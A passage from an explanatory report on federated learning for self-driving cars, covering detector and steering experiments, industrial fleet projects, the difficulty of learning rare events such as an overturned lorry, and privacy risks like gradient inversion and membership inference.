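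The study has no single-client baseline, so it doesn't measure how much a car gains by joining. It did find that spreading data thinly across clients hurts performance. When 60 clients each received a separate sixtieth of KITTI, the shared detector scored 69.7%, compared with 83% to 88% when four clients divided the same dataset. The researchers then gave each client five of the 60 parts, with overlap between neighbouring clients, and the score rose to 88.1%. A private car can't use its neighbours' recordings, but it can record for longer before it trains. The improvement may also come partly from extra computation, since each client trained on five times as many images per round.

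A car's hardware also affects how much it contributes to the shared model. On BDD100K, the shared detector scored 66.3% when the two clients with the most data trained on images 960 pixels wide and the others on images 640 pixels wide. It scored 57.4% when the two large clients trained on images 320 pixels wide. If many of the participating cars are older and have to train on smaller images to save memory, their updates could make the shared model worse for everyone.

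A shared model is not always the best one for a particular client. Cherukuri and colleagues trained one group of clients on daytime images and another on night images. The daytime YOLOv8 model scored 62.5% by day and 51.3% at night, while the night model scored 48.6% by day and 54.2% at night. They also compared detectors that trained in one kind of weather with a detector that trained in all of them:

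| Weather in the test | Trained in that weather only | Trained in all weathers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| Overcast | 65.5% | 62.1% |
| Cloudy | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Rainy | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Snowy | 63.6% | 57.9% |

The specialist model was almost six points better in snow and no better in rain. This is some evidence for personalised models, at least in snowy regions. But the paper used one client's images as the test set and does not make clear whether that client also took part in training. If it did, the scores would be too high.

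The choice of cars also matters. *Sense4FL* (2025) simulated cars that collect images along routes the server can't predict exactly, using nuImages, a set of labelled driving images. Its method selects cars and decides what they collect so that the combined data resembles the data of the whole area. It measures the mismatch by the earth mover's distance, the smallest share of one distribution that has to move to turn it into another. If 80% of the objects one car records are vehicles and 20% are pedestrians, while the area as a whole has 60% and 40%, a fifth of the car's distribution would have to move. In the simulation, this method gave better detection than the alternatives. It suits training for an area's typical traffic, but a car with unusual recordings would score badly even if they contained the only examples of a rare object.

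### Steering

Researchers have applied federated learning to steering for several years, mostly without letting the models drive. Lian and López review several of these studies, where vehicles exchanged model parameters and researchers measured the root-mean-square error, or a similar average, between predicted and recorded steering angles. An earlier system, CRCHFL, drove in two CARLA towns, but its researchers trained and tested it on the same maps and compared selected scenes by eye.

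A federated steering model may have the same root-mean-square error as one trained on pooled data and still drive differently, because this average can hide the mistakes that matter most in steering. Suppose one model is always wrong by 1 degree, and another is exactly right 99 times out of 100 and wrong by 10 degrees the other time. Both have a root-mean-square error of 1 degree. Constant small corrections could keep the first car in its lane, but the second car might leave the road if its one mistake lasted long enough on a bend.

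### NVIDIA's cross-border platform

Cross-silo training is already in commercial use. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a platform that had been in production for more than a year, with two clients in different countries and a server in Japan. It runs on NVIDIA FLARE, the company's open-source software for federated learning. The platform grew from two data scientists to about 30 in a year, and the team has trained and released a dozen models.

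The platform serves a company that operates in several countries and can't freely move recordings between them. NVIDIA could train a separate model for each country, but each would need its own regulatory approval, which would mean a lot of paperwork with dozens of models. A single global model would avoid this, but it could only replace the national models if it performed at least as well as they do.

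NVIDIA had only two clients, each with a lot of data, and chose cyclic weight transfer to avoid conflicts between their gradients. The training produces separate modules instead of one end-to-end model. These include a detector for traffic lights and road markings, a model that recognises open car doors and lit lamps, a radar model that locates obstacles, a model that predicts where other road users will go, and a model that finds low barriers and pillars in car parks.

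NVIDIA reports that most of the dozen models have "equivalent or superior" metrics compared with models trained locally, which suggests that some did worse. It publishes no figures. Its one example is a road sign that the model trained in the United States recognises only as a whole, while the federated model also reads the sign's two labels, 80 and 12. That is useful, but one example isn't enough to tell how often the federated model gets signs right.

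There is no baseline trained on pooled data either. NVIDIA may be unable to train one across borders, because it built the platform to work within restrictions on moving data. It could still split one country's recordings in two, train with and without federation, and publish the difference. The company writes that global training may not improve overall metrics much but can help with uncommon situations missing from some countries' data.

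Most of the practical difficulties were ordinary. A training run can last days or weeks, and network outages of five to ten minutes kept stopping some clients' jobs while the server waited for them indefinitely. These failures went unexplained at first, and they ended after the FLARE developers added automatic recovery. One 200 MB model grew much larger in transit because the software converted it to another format and back. Every change to one private data centre's network settings needed several approvals.

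The clients on NVIDIA's platform are data centres, and the recordings left the cars before training began. NVIDIA has shown that two large archives in different countries can contribute to one model over a long period, but its platform doesn't test whether cars can learn from recordings that nobody uploads.

### The Swedish fleet projects

AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes a project by Volvo Cars, its driving-software partner Zenseact and AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied AI. It started in January 2023 with a budget of about 5.5 million kronor, well under a million US dollars. The partners wanted to prepare the technology for training models in vehicles, using Volvo's and Zenseact's development fleet. They also planned to work out how much computing power and storage the next generation of cars would need.

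The project was due to end in March 2026 according to AI Sweden, and in June 2026 according to *Federated Fleet Learning*, a page on the site of Vinnova, the government innovation agency that funds the project. Neither page reports results, so the project has not yet shown publicly what training in its cars achieved.

Two student theses offer some evidence on the same questions. The earlier one, *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, addresses the lack of people to label images inside a car. It tested labels generated by the vehicle itself and training methods that need few or no labels. Federated learning was "on par with or slightly less effective than" traditional training on the tasks it studied. AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data* credits this work with partly inspiring the fleet project.

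The other thesis, *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, is about which frames a car should train on when it can't use them all. The experiments used Zenseact's open dataset, first with all the images in one place and then with four federated clients. The method computes the average and spread of the detector's internal features on images of ordinary daytime city driving, then measures how far each new frame lies from that average, relative to the spread (the Mahalanobis distance). A value of 15 is unusual for a feature that normally varies between 9 and 11, but not for one that normally varies between 0 and 20. The car keeps the frames that lie far from the average.

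The reference has to be updated as the detector learns. When the method kept the original reference, the share of frames it accepted drifted from the intended 20% to 77%. Regular updates fixed this. Compared with picking the same number of frames at random, the method's gains in detection were "positive but modest". It was more useful for coverage, since it reliably favoured frames from new or under-represented conditions. The federated version showed the same pattern as the centralised one.

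More recent work concentrates on learning without labels and on differences between cars. Insight Events (2026) listed a talk by two Zenseact researchers on federated self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the images themselves, for example by filling in hidden parts. In *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* (November 2026), the state-owned research institute RISE announced a paper it wrote with Zenseact. The paper covers training camera-based detectors across cars without sending images to a data centre, and transferring knowledge between generations of cars.

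Without a way to transfer knowledge from an old model to a new one, a carmaker might have to build a new model and collect new data each time it updates the vehicle platform, according to RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, an advertisement for a thesis project. Such a transfer would preserve some of the benefit of earlier recordings, including those that never left the cars.

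Several projects are due to finish in 2027:

- The DREAM project, which RISE leads, runs from September 2025 to August 2027 with a budget of 15.8 million kronor. It also studies how to compress what the cars send.
- Vinnova's *DART2* describes a smaller collaboration between RISE, Zenseact and NVIDIA's FLARE team that runs until June 2027. It will test self-supervised learning and distillation between organisations, so its clients will be silos again.
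- Vinnova's *Continuous, Active Federated Learning for Data Streams* covers training on live data that the car doesn't store for long. A model that learns only from the latest driving may forget what it learned before, and AI Sweden lists this among the problems to study.

None of these projects reports training a driving model in customers' cars. Work on commercial vehicles has come closer to everyday use, but for tasks other than driving. A project by Volvo's truck business, the mining company Boliden and others demonstrated road slipperiness monitoring on ten small computers of the kind used to process data in vehicles, and Vinnova reports that the project also improved predictive maintenance. A model that estimates when a part will wear out is much smaller than one that drives, and its mistakes are less dangerous.

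### Dividing old data and adding new data

Most of these experiments split one existing dataset into pieces and treat each piece as a separate client's data. This design measures how much worse a model performs with federated training than with training on the pooled data, but not how much new data from a fleet would help, because every recording was already in one place.

Experiments compare federated and pooled training on the same data, the recordings a carmaker has already uploaded, and pooled training should normally perform better. But to decide whether to use federated learning, the carmaker needs to compare pooled training on those recordings with federated training on both those recordings and the ones left in its cars. With the additional data, federated training could perform better even if it is a less efficient way to train.

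The two scaling studies that measured open-loop error lead to very different estimates of how much *L* would reduce error. Suppose the cars hold 100 times as much data as the maker has uploaded, and federation itself raises the error by 10%. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, error fell as a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so 100 times the data would multiply the error by 100^−0.188, or 0.42. Even with the 10% penalty, the error would be less than half of what it was. In the study by Naumann and colleagues, the error had a floor, and unlimited data of the same mix would have removed only about 6.6% of the error at 8,192 hours. With the 10% penalty, the federated model would be about 3% worse than the one trained on uploaded data.

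Both calculations assume that the cars' recordings contain the same mix of situations as the uploaded ones. Federation would do better if the cars could select and train mainly on frames of situations missing from the archive. Of these experiments, the Swedish thesis on novel frames comes closest to this, but it used frames from a dataset Zenseact had already collected and found only modest gains in detection.

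The detection experiments also use labels that private cars wouldn't have. In Cherukuri and colleagues' simulation, every image on every client came with accurate bounding boxes. A car could label images with its own detector, but those pseudo-labels would repeat the detector's mistakes. Imitation learning needs no boxes, so a test like FedE2E is closer to what private cars could do. However, its recordings came from a simulator, and each client had more than 70,000 examples from a single town, so the clients were more like companies than individual cars.

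A more realistic experiment would give a simulated carmaker a small share of a large dataset and leave the rest, unlabelled, on thousands of simulated cars. Researchers could compare three models: one trained only on the carmaker's share, a federated model that also uses the cars' data, and one trained on the carmaker's share plus uploaded clips that use as much network traffic as the federated training. None of the studies described here ran this comparison. The test set would also need enough unusual situations to show a difference between the models. Cherukuri and colleagues excluded trains from their BDD100K tests and four rare categories, including people in wheelchairs, police vehicles and ambulances, from their nuScenes tests because the datasets had too few examples to train on.

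## Can federated learning teach a model the rare events that single cars meet?

Federated learning can teach a shared model about a rare event that one car met, but the standard method does it poorly. The car has to notice the event, keep the recording, find a correct label and train on it. Its update then has to affect the shared model after being averaged with thousands of updates from cars that met nothing unusual. Researchers have proposed fixes for several of these steps, but have tested them mainly on small photographs or common road users, and none of the fixes gives engineers the recording.

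### An overturned lorry at night

Suppose a lorry has overturned on an unlit motorway, with its underside facing the traffic. A camera records axles and a dark rectangle where a detector would normally find tail lights. The first car to arrive brakes hard and steers around the lorry, and its software can treat the sudden braking as a reason to keep the recording. The fiftieth car crawls past in a queue, so its speed doesn't give the software that reason, although its cameras record the lorry from closer and in better light. The detector can't reliably flag the scene either, because it may not recognise the lorry.

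Storing the clip is the easy step, since the car's drive has room for thousands. The car has to keep the clip until it has parked, charged and taken part in training, perhaps several times over some weeks.

Rare examples are lost at each step between the road and the training round, and the losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 cars pass overturned lorries in a year. Their software detects half of the scenes and keeps 90% of those clips, the cars label 30% of them correctly, and the server picks one car in ten for training. About 14 cars then contribute a correct example (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1). If the cars with wrong labels train as well, about 32 contribute a wrong one. These percentages are invented, but a larger fleet would not change the ratio of correct to wrong labels, because both would increase in proportion.

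### How a car labels what it does not recognise

A car can produce pseudo-labels by running a model on its own images and keeping the high-confidence outputs. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data in Smart Cities using Federated Learning* (2020) describes an early version for vehicles, in which cars first train a shared model on their labelled data and then use it to label the rest.

Later methods check the labels more carefully. *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology done with Zenseact, trains a model to mark which pixels of an image show road. The model labels a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an image, then learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy, for example a blurred one with inverted colours. Training uses the label only if the model's average confidence across the image is above 99%.

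This works least well for the lorry. If the model is confident and right, it has little left to learn. If it is confident and wrong, perhaps taking the underside for a bridge, training strengthens the mistake. If it is unsure, the confidence filter removes the example. In the thesis, each pixel is either road or not road, so the lowest possible confidence is 50%. The car skips any image whose average confidence is below 99%, which happens when more than 2% of the pixels are at 50%, even if all the others are at 100%. The filter therefore removes scenes with a large unfamiliar object along with the bad labels. In object detection, a lorry that the model is unsure about may get no box, and training then treats it as background.

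Federated pseudo-labelling helps in ordinary scenes. The students simulated five cars, each with 1,000 unlabelled images and the same 100 labelled ones. Their error measure is 0 when the predicted road matches the labelled road exactly and 1 when the two don't overlap. The error was 0.179 for a model trained on the 100 labelled images alone, 0.156 with federated pseudo-labelling and 0.151 when one computer held all the images. Labels for all 5,100 images lowered it to 0.136, so the federated version achieved about half of the improvement that full labelling gave.

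Object detection is harder, because the model has to find each object as well as name it. *Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) reports a test with 20,000 dashcam images from BDD100K. The server had labelled images from cloudy weather, and three clients had unlabelled images from overcast, rainy and snowy weather. In its method, FedSTO, each client labels its images with a running average of its own recent models, which worked better in rain and snow than labelling with the shared model. At first, clients train only the backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, so that wrong labels can't spoil the parts that locate and name objects.

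*Closer to Reality* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) added the memory limits of a car's computer. The clients kept the backbone frozen and trained on images of 640 by 360 pixels, which cut the memory needed from 8.89 GB to 1.25 GB. The method, FedMox, gives the detector several alternative sets of final layers and blends each new average with the server's previous model. The table gives mean average precision on BDD100K.

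| Test | Server's labels only | FedAvg with pseudo-labels | The paper's method | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSTO, 3 clients | 51.1% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| FedMox, 3 clients | 43.4% | 43.2% | 48.6% | not given |
| FedMox, 9 clients | 43.4% | 44.8% | 47.5% | not given |

The two papers used different detectors, so only scores in the same row are comparable. FedSTO scored close to training with full labels. Under the tighter memory limits, plain FedAvg with pseudo-labels gained almost nothing.

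Sun and colleagues give a formula that explains why more unlabelled data is not always enough. The error of the averaged model on the test data has the upper bound

$$\mathcal{L} \le \hat{\mathcal{L}} + d + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \varepsilon_p$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the error on the training data, *d* measures how far the clients' data differs from the test data, *n* is the number of unlabelled images and $\varepsilon_p$ is the error in the pseudo-labels. Using 18,000 unlabelled images instead of 2,000 cuts the third term to a third of its size but doesn't change $\varepsilon_p$, which is probably largest for objects like the overturned lorry.

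Neither test measured that case. Both used five common categories (people, cars, buses, trucks and traffic signs), so they show how well pseudo-labels work for familiar objects in unfamiliar weather. Even among these five, results were uneven for the less common ones. In a FedSTO test with 100 clients, accuracy on buses in the clients' data rose from 16% to 57% when the server picked a tenth of the clients each round, but only to 38% when it picked a fifth. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, FedSTO beat plain FedAvg on cars but scored lower on trucks (18% against 25%).

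### Better sources of labels

A car sees the same object several times. A model that is unsure of a dark shape 100 metres away may recognise it as a lorry at 20 metres, and software can then track the lorry back through the video and label the earlier frames. *PseudoProp* (2022) uses motion between frames in this way to correct pseudo-labels in driving video. This is probably the most useful way to correct the lorry's labels, provided that the model recognises it at some point.

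Larger models may recognise more kinds of object. An open-vocabulary detector finds objects from a written description, so a carmaker could have it look for an "overturned lorry" without having trained it on that category. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy when people label only 1% or 10% of the images as when they label all of them, though it tested this on COCO and Pascal VOC, which are collections of everyday photographs. A car may not have enough memory for such a model. According to *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025), labels from open-vocabulary models include inaccurate boxes and boxes around objects that aren't there.

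Cars can also check each other's labels. *SemiFed* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) accepts a pseudo-label only if models from several clients agree on it with high confidence. This removes mistakes that only one car's model makes, but if no model has learned to recognise an overturned lorry, the models will either disagree or agree on the wrong label.

*Cooperative Pseudo Labeling for Unsupervised Federated Classification* (2025) addresses a different bias. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tends to assign too many images to certain categories, so the server sets the same quota of pseudo-labels for every category. Equal quotas work badly for very rare objects. With 10,000 pseudo-labels and ten categories, each category gets 1,000. If only 50 images show an overturned lorry, at least 950 of the labels in that category are wrong.

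A model can learn the wrong cue even when the labels are correct. According to *FedUDG* (2026), a model may learn a shortcut that holds only in one client's surroundings, and averaging can then spread it to other clients. For example, if every overturned lorry in the recordings has blue police lights beside it, the model may learn to look for the lights instead of the lorry.

Imitation learning avoids much of this trouble, because a planner can copy the first driver's path around the lorry without anyone naming the object. The Chalmers students also tested this approach, with a model that predicted 17 points on the car's path, up to 165 metres ahead, from one image. They divided 1,635 training images among five simulated cars. The average error was 2.54 metres for models that each trained on one car's images, 2.12 metres for the pooled model and 1.95 metres for the federated one. With so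 little data, the pooled model may have done worse than the federated one by chance, and the students recommend repeating the test on other samples.

Data preparation can easily remove rare events. The students' model needed a path of at least 165 metres for every image, so they removed 17,705 images whose recordings didn't cover that distance. Images from a car that stopped in front of an overturned lorry would have been removed unless the car drove on before the recording ended.

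Self-supervised learning needs neither a driver nor labels. The model can learn, for example, to give similar descriptions of two altered copies of the same image. The thesis cites DINO, a Facebook method from 2021, whose image models learned to separate objects from their surroundings. Such training could help a model distinguish a lorry's underside from a bridge, but the maker still needs some labelled examples or recorded driving to teach the car to stop.

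### One car in 10,000

Suppose the lorry has passed all these steps, and one car in a fleet of 10,000 has a correctly labelled recording. A single parameter *w* stands for how strongly the model treats such a shape as an obstacle, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (reliably). The shared model starts at 0. The car with the recording trains until *w* is 1, and the other 9,999 leave it at 0. If every car has the same amount of data, FedAvg's weighted average is

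$$w = \frac{1 \times 1 + 9{,}999 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

Each further round closes another ten-thousandth of the remaining gap, so *w* would need about 6,900 rounds to reach 0.5.

Training on the other cars may also reduce *w*. These cars drive under dark bridges and past shadows, and each trip teaches the model not to brake for a dark rectangle. If this reduces *w* by 1% per round in each of the other cars, *w* settles at about 0.01.

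In a fleet of a million cars, about 100 would have such a recording, and their combined share would still be one part in 10,000. But the model would learn more from 100 different lorries than from one, and engineers could give those recordings more weight with less risk that the model memorises a single scene.

Choosing cars at random makes the result depend on chance. If the server picks 100 of the 10,000 cars in each round, there is a 37% chance that the car that met the lorry never takes part in 100 rounds. When it does, it contributes 1% of that round's average, and if the other cars then pull *w* back by 1% per round, half of the gain is gone after 69 more rounds.

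Pooling the recordings would dilute the clip just as much, but an engineer could then find it and repeat it 1,000 times. In federated learning, the car or the server has to give the event more weight without anyone having seen it.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The most direct fix is to give the car that met the lorry more weight in the average. If it counts 100 times as much as any other car, its share rises to about 1%, and *w* settles at about 0.5 instead of 0.01. A wrong label from a heavily weighted car gains the same influence, which is dangerous if wrong labels are common. Differential privacy has the opposite effect, because it limits how far any one car can change the model.

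Many methods change the training inside each car instead. A classifier gives each category *c* a score $f_c$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of the category's frequency $\pi_c$ during training, so that the error for an image whose correct category is *y* becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,f_y + \tau \log \pi_y}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,f_c + \tau \log \pi_c}}$$

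where τ sets the strength of the correction. For a category that makes up one example in 10,000, with τ = 1, the added term is −9.2. The model has to learn a higher score for the rare category to overcome this handicap. On the road the car leaves the handicap out, so the rare category keeps its higher score.

The cars or the server need to know how often each category occurs. *FedLF* (Lu, Li and Jiang, 2024) has each client scale its scores by its own local counts, so no counts leave the client. If a category is missing from a client's data, the method cuts that category's scores to a quarter. This is meant to stop clients that have never seen a category from training the model against it.

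In *FedLTLib*, Lin and Wang (2026) compared 13 methods on sets of small photographs in which the most common category had up to 100 times as many images as the rarest. Most of the 20 simulated clients had no images of the rare categories. With 100 categories and the strongest imbalance, FedAvg classified 40.6% of test images correctly, while the best method, FedYoYo, classified 52.8% correctly. FedYoYo combines logit adjustment with training the model to give consistent answers for altered copies of an image.

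However, five of the nine methods designed for rare categories scored lower overall than FedAvg in that test. Overall accuracy can also hide how a model performs on rare categories. In the tests with 200 categories, FedAvg's accuracy was often close to zero on rare categories, although it remained moderate on common ones.

The benchmarks' ratio of 100 to 1 is mild compared with one car in 10,000. The methods tested on them give extra weight to rare categories, but many rare driving events are unusual forms of common ones. If a detector labels the overturned lorry a "truck", the lorry falls into a category with millions of examples and gets no extra weight. The maker would have to add a category for overturned lorries, which is possible only after somebody has thought of them.

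### Choosing cars and grouping them

The server can also look for the right cars. *Sense4FL* treats a city as a set of street blocks and estimates which blocks each car is likely to pass through. The shared model's total error is then a weighted sum over blocks:

$$F(w) = \sum_{b} l_b\, F_b(w)$$

where $F_b$ is the model's error in block *b* and the weights $l_b$ add up to 1. The maker can base the weights on traffic or on the probability of accidents, and raise them near schools. The server needs an estimate of what each block contains, which can come from satellite images, traffic information or statistics that some cars send instead of images.

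This suits risks with a known location, such as a junction where many cyclists turn, but a lorry can overturn almost anywhere. After such an accident, a carmaker could get the time and place from traffic reports and ask the cars that passed to train on their recordings, if they still have them. The *Sense4FL* paper also mentions work by Cho and colleagues, who found that training converges faster when the server chooses clients on whose data the model has a high error. The model would have a high error on an unusual recording, but also on data with bad labels or from a dirty camera.

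Another option is to replace the single average with a separate one for each group of similar clients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-level Personalized Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data*, grouped 50 simulated clients by the similarity of their model parameters. On ten categories of small photographs, grouping raised FedAvg's accuracy from 40.4% to 45.2% with four groups, and to 43.3% with six.

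Grouping cars helps with events that are rare in the whole fleet but common somewhere. If 100 cars in a million have met reindeer and all of them belong to a northern group of 1,000, they make up one car in 10,000 across the fleet but one in ten within the group. Grouping would not bring together the cars that have passed an overturned lorry, because they are otherwise ordinary. Groups can still protect local needs. According to *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), clients can differ in which categories are rare, so one balanced model doesn't suit them all. Lin and Wang also found that some balancing methods made the model worse for clients whose everyday categories were rare elsewhere.

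### What engineers lose when the recording stays in the car

Even if the update survives the averaging, the engineers have only a slightly different set of parameters. With the clip, they could do much more:

- They could inspect it. The Chalmers students noticed by looking at images that the dataset's own labels marked a motorway railing and a stone wall as road. In a real fleet, nobody would see such mistakes.
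- They could label it again when they add a category or change what counts as an obstacle.
- They could rebuild the scene in a simulator, move the lorry to another lane, add rain, and let every new version of the software drive past it.
- They could keep it for later models, long after the car has deleted its copy or its owner has scrapped the car.

The car can make up for some of this by keeping the clip, so that a better model can label it again after a software update and the next shared model can train on it. The car could also send the positions and speeds of the vehicles without any images. Engineers could reconstruct the traffic from this data, but not how a lorry's underside looked in headlights, which is what confused the detector.

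The simplest way to collect clips of rare events is to ask car owners for them. If 100 cars in a million have recorded an overturned lorry and one owner in five agrees, the maker receives 20 clips, or about 3 GB. Zenseact blurred faces and number plates in its open dataset, and the car can do the same before uploading a clip. Consent would be uneven, because owners who were partly to blame for a crash have good reason to refuse. Still, the model would probably learn more from 20 clips labelled by people, which engineers can repeat in training as often as they like, than from 100 federated updates diluted by averaging.

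Federated learning therefore has a narrower role for rare events. It makes most sense for recordings that owners won't share or that can't legally be moved, and for unusual moments too numerous to upload and label. For the overturned lorry, once a car has noticed it, it makes more sense to ask for the recording.

### Situations that no car has met

Updates and clips both depend on some car having been there. For anything else, developers have to invent the situation, usually in a simulator.

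In *Federated Learning Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Extreme Scenarios*, Zhang, Hou and Ho used federated learning to teach simulated cars to cross a junction with broken traffic lights. Other vehicles drove straight through at an aggressive speed, even when the junction was occupied. Three cars learned by reinforcement learning to turn left, go straight and turn right, controlling only their acceleration, and a roadside server averaged their models. The researchers set the rewards and penalties. With a small penalty for collisions, the car crashed in 9% of test runs and took about 45 time steps to cross. With a small penalty for lost time, it never crashed but took about 75 time steps.

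The federated model reached a chosen level of reward after 4,593 time steps. Three separately trained models needed 6,068 on average, and a single model trained on all three manoeuvres needed 9,841. The federated model also had fewer collisions than either alternative in all three manoeuvres. But its three cars trained at the same time, so at a given step it had probably had about three times as much practice as the single model.

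This experiment uses federated learning to divide up the practice. The data came from a simulator, with no privacy to protect, so one computer could have collected all of it. The junction was also very simple, with one lane in each direction and no buildings to block the view. The researchers based the situation on the US road safety agency's descriptions of what typically happens just before crashes, so human drivers had already met it.

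## Does keeping the data in the car keep it private?

Keeping recordings in the car avoids the large risk of a central archive of everyone's trips, which a thief could copy or the maker could misuse. It does not make training private, because the parameters a car sends can reveal something about what it recorded. Engineers can hide each car's update from the server or limit how much any one car can change the model, but that limit also makes it harder to learn from an event that only one car has encountered. Most legal duties still apply when training happens in the car.

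### Who appears in a driving record

A car's outward cameras film pedestrians, other drivers, number plates and front doors. Cameras and microphones inside may record the driver and passengers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, a list of data that companies need clearance to send abroad, covers data about owners, drivers, passengers and people outside the car. For self-driving companies, it classes routes, driving habits, video, in-car audio, face and voice prints, and driver-monitoring results as sensitive.

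A car's route alone can reveal where its owner lives and works, because the car is usually parked at the owner's address overnight and near their job during the working day. Regular stops at a clinic or a mosque can also reveal the owner's health or religion. Owners can at least agree to the recording, but pedestrians usually don't know about it.

General Motors is an example of how a carmaker can misuse such data. In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM and its OnStar subsidiary had collected and sold precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without drivers' proper consent. The data, including speeding and hard braking, reached insurers through data brokers, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). According to Fortune (2025), GM took readings as often as every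 three seconds, and some drivers unexpectedly paid more for insurance or lost their cover. GM closed the programme less than two months after a New York Times investigation.

The FTC's final order of January 2026 bans GM from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, and must let US consumers request a copy of their data or ask for it to be deleted.

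Federated learning would not have prevented this. GM collected the data to sell it, and a carmaker can train a shared model inside its cars while uploading their locations for another purpose.

### Rebuilding an image from an update

A car calculates its update from its recordings, and in the simplest case anyone who sees the update can work out what was recorded. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The gradient for each weight is then $s\,x_i$ and the gradient for *b* is *s*, where *s* measures how strongly the model's error depends on the total. Dividing a weight's gradient by the gradient for *b* gives the pixel. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and *s* is 0.5, the car sends 0.1, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.5, and the server can recover all three pixels exactly by dividing the first three numbers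 by the last.

Adding up gradients from several images helps protect the images. If a second image has pixel brightnesses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 and the same *s*, the car sends 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Dividing the first three numbers by the last now gives three identical grey pixels.

Image networks usually start with other kinds of layer, so an attacker has to search for the image instead. A gradient inversion attack starts from random noise, calculates the gradient that this noise would have produced, and adjusts the pixels until the result is close to the gradient *g* that the car sent:

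$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\; g\big)$$

Here θ is the shared model's parameters, which the server already has, *y* is the label, and *d* measures the distance between two gradients. Attackers usually add a term that favours smooth, natural-looking images.

Batch normalisation statistics can help the attacker. By default, a car that takes one training step returns a mixture of 90% of the server's old average and 10% of the average over its own images. If the server sent an average brightness of 100 and gets back 108, the car's images averaged 10 × 108 − 9 × 100 = 180, which suggests snow. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, used this calculation in a stronger attack than earlier ones. Keeping the statistics in the car, as FedBN does, prevents this calculation, but their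 attack still beat the earlier method when they estimated the statistics from other images.

They then ran the first such attacks on object detectors, in conditions that favoured the attacker. Each client trained on a single image, and the attacker knew the correct labels. With the detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) in normal training mode, the attacks recovered only noise or a faint overall colour. The researchers also tested whether the attacker could tell which changes brought a guess closer to the true image. At points on the way from noise to the true image, they compared a step towards it with ten random steps of the same size. In 88% to 97% of comparisons, at least one random step scored better on the attacker's measure.

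YOLOv8-nano leaked faint outlines when the client trained with its batch normalisation statistics frozen. Valadi and colleagues consider freezing them unrealistic for YOLOv8, although a car with memory for only a few images at a time would have a reason to do it. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture.

These results are reassuring for cars but leave several gaps. The images were everyday photographs, not driving scenes, and the attacker had no model of what a street usually looks like. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes newer attacks that use image generators to fill in missing detail, and others that work on large batches or combine leaks from several rounds. The results also assume that the server follows the procedure. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025)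 distinguishes such servers from malicious ones, which alter the model to make it leak more, for instance by inserting a layer like the one in the three-pixel example. Valadi and colleagues point out that clients can detect such changes, but in a car the maker also writes the software that would have to detect them.

Rare recordings are probably the most exposed. If a car picks out its three most unusual frames and trains on them once, its update is much easier to invert than one that blends 600 ordinary images over several passes.

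### Testing whether a recording was used

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a recording tries to determine whether the model trained on it. Models tend to be more confident and make smaller errors on examples they have seen, so an unusually small error suggests the recording was in the training data. *PQFed* (2025) notes that models are most vulnerable if they trained on small datasets or perform much better on their training data than on new data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that privacy can conflict with safety, because training a vision model to withstand deliberately altered images, such as road signs with misleading stickers, makes membership easier to detect.

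Federated learning lets an attacker study a model over many rounds of training instead of only once it is finished. *United We Defend* (2026) tested defences against seven attacks that track how the model behaves on a recording from round to round. One of them, FedMIA, uses other clients' updates to estimate how a model that was not trained on the recording would behave on it, then checks whether the suspected client's model behaves differently. Another measures how quickly the model's confidence on the recording rises over the rounds.

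For a driver, the danger is that a positive result shows where the car was and when. An attacker who already has a car's clip of a protest, or something very close to it, could test whether the clip was used to compute that car's update. An update that the server can link to one car reveals much more than the finished model, which is trained on recordings from thousands of cars.

According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), defences based on knowledge distillation typically cut the attacks' accuracy to between 50% and 55%, with only small changes in the model's own accuracy. An attack accuracy of 50% is usually no better than tossing a coin. Those tests used shopping records and small photographs, and an average can hide a few recordings that remain easy to identify. If only one car filmed an overturned lorry, that recording is likely to be one of them, because the model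 has nothing similar to blend it with.

### Secure aggregation

The server only needs the sum of the updates, so each car can hide its own. In secure aggregation, each pair of cars agrees on a random number, and one car adds it to its update while the other subtracts it from its own. The table applies this to the three cars that learned a following distance, whose weighted parameters were 0.75, 0.45 and 0.25.

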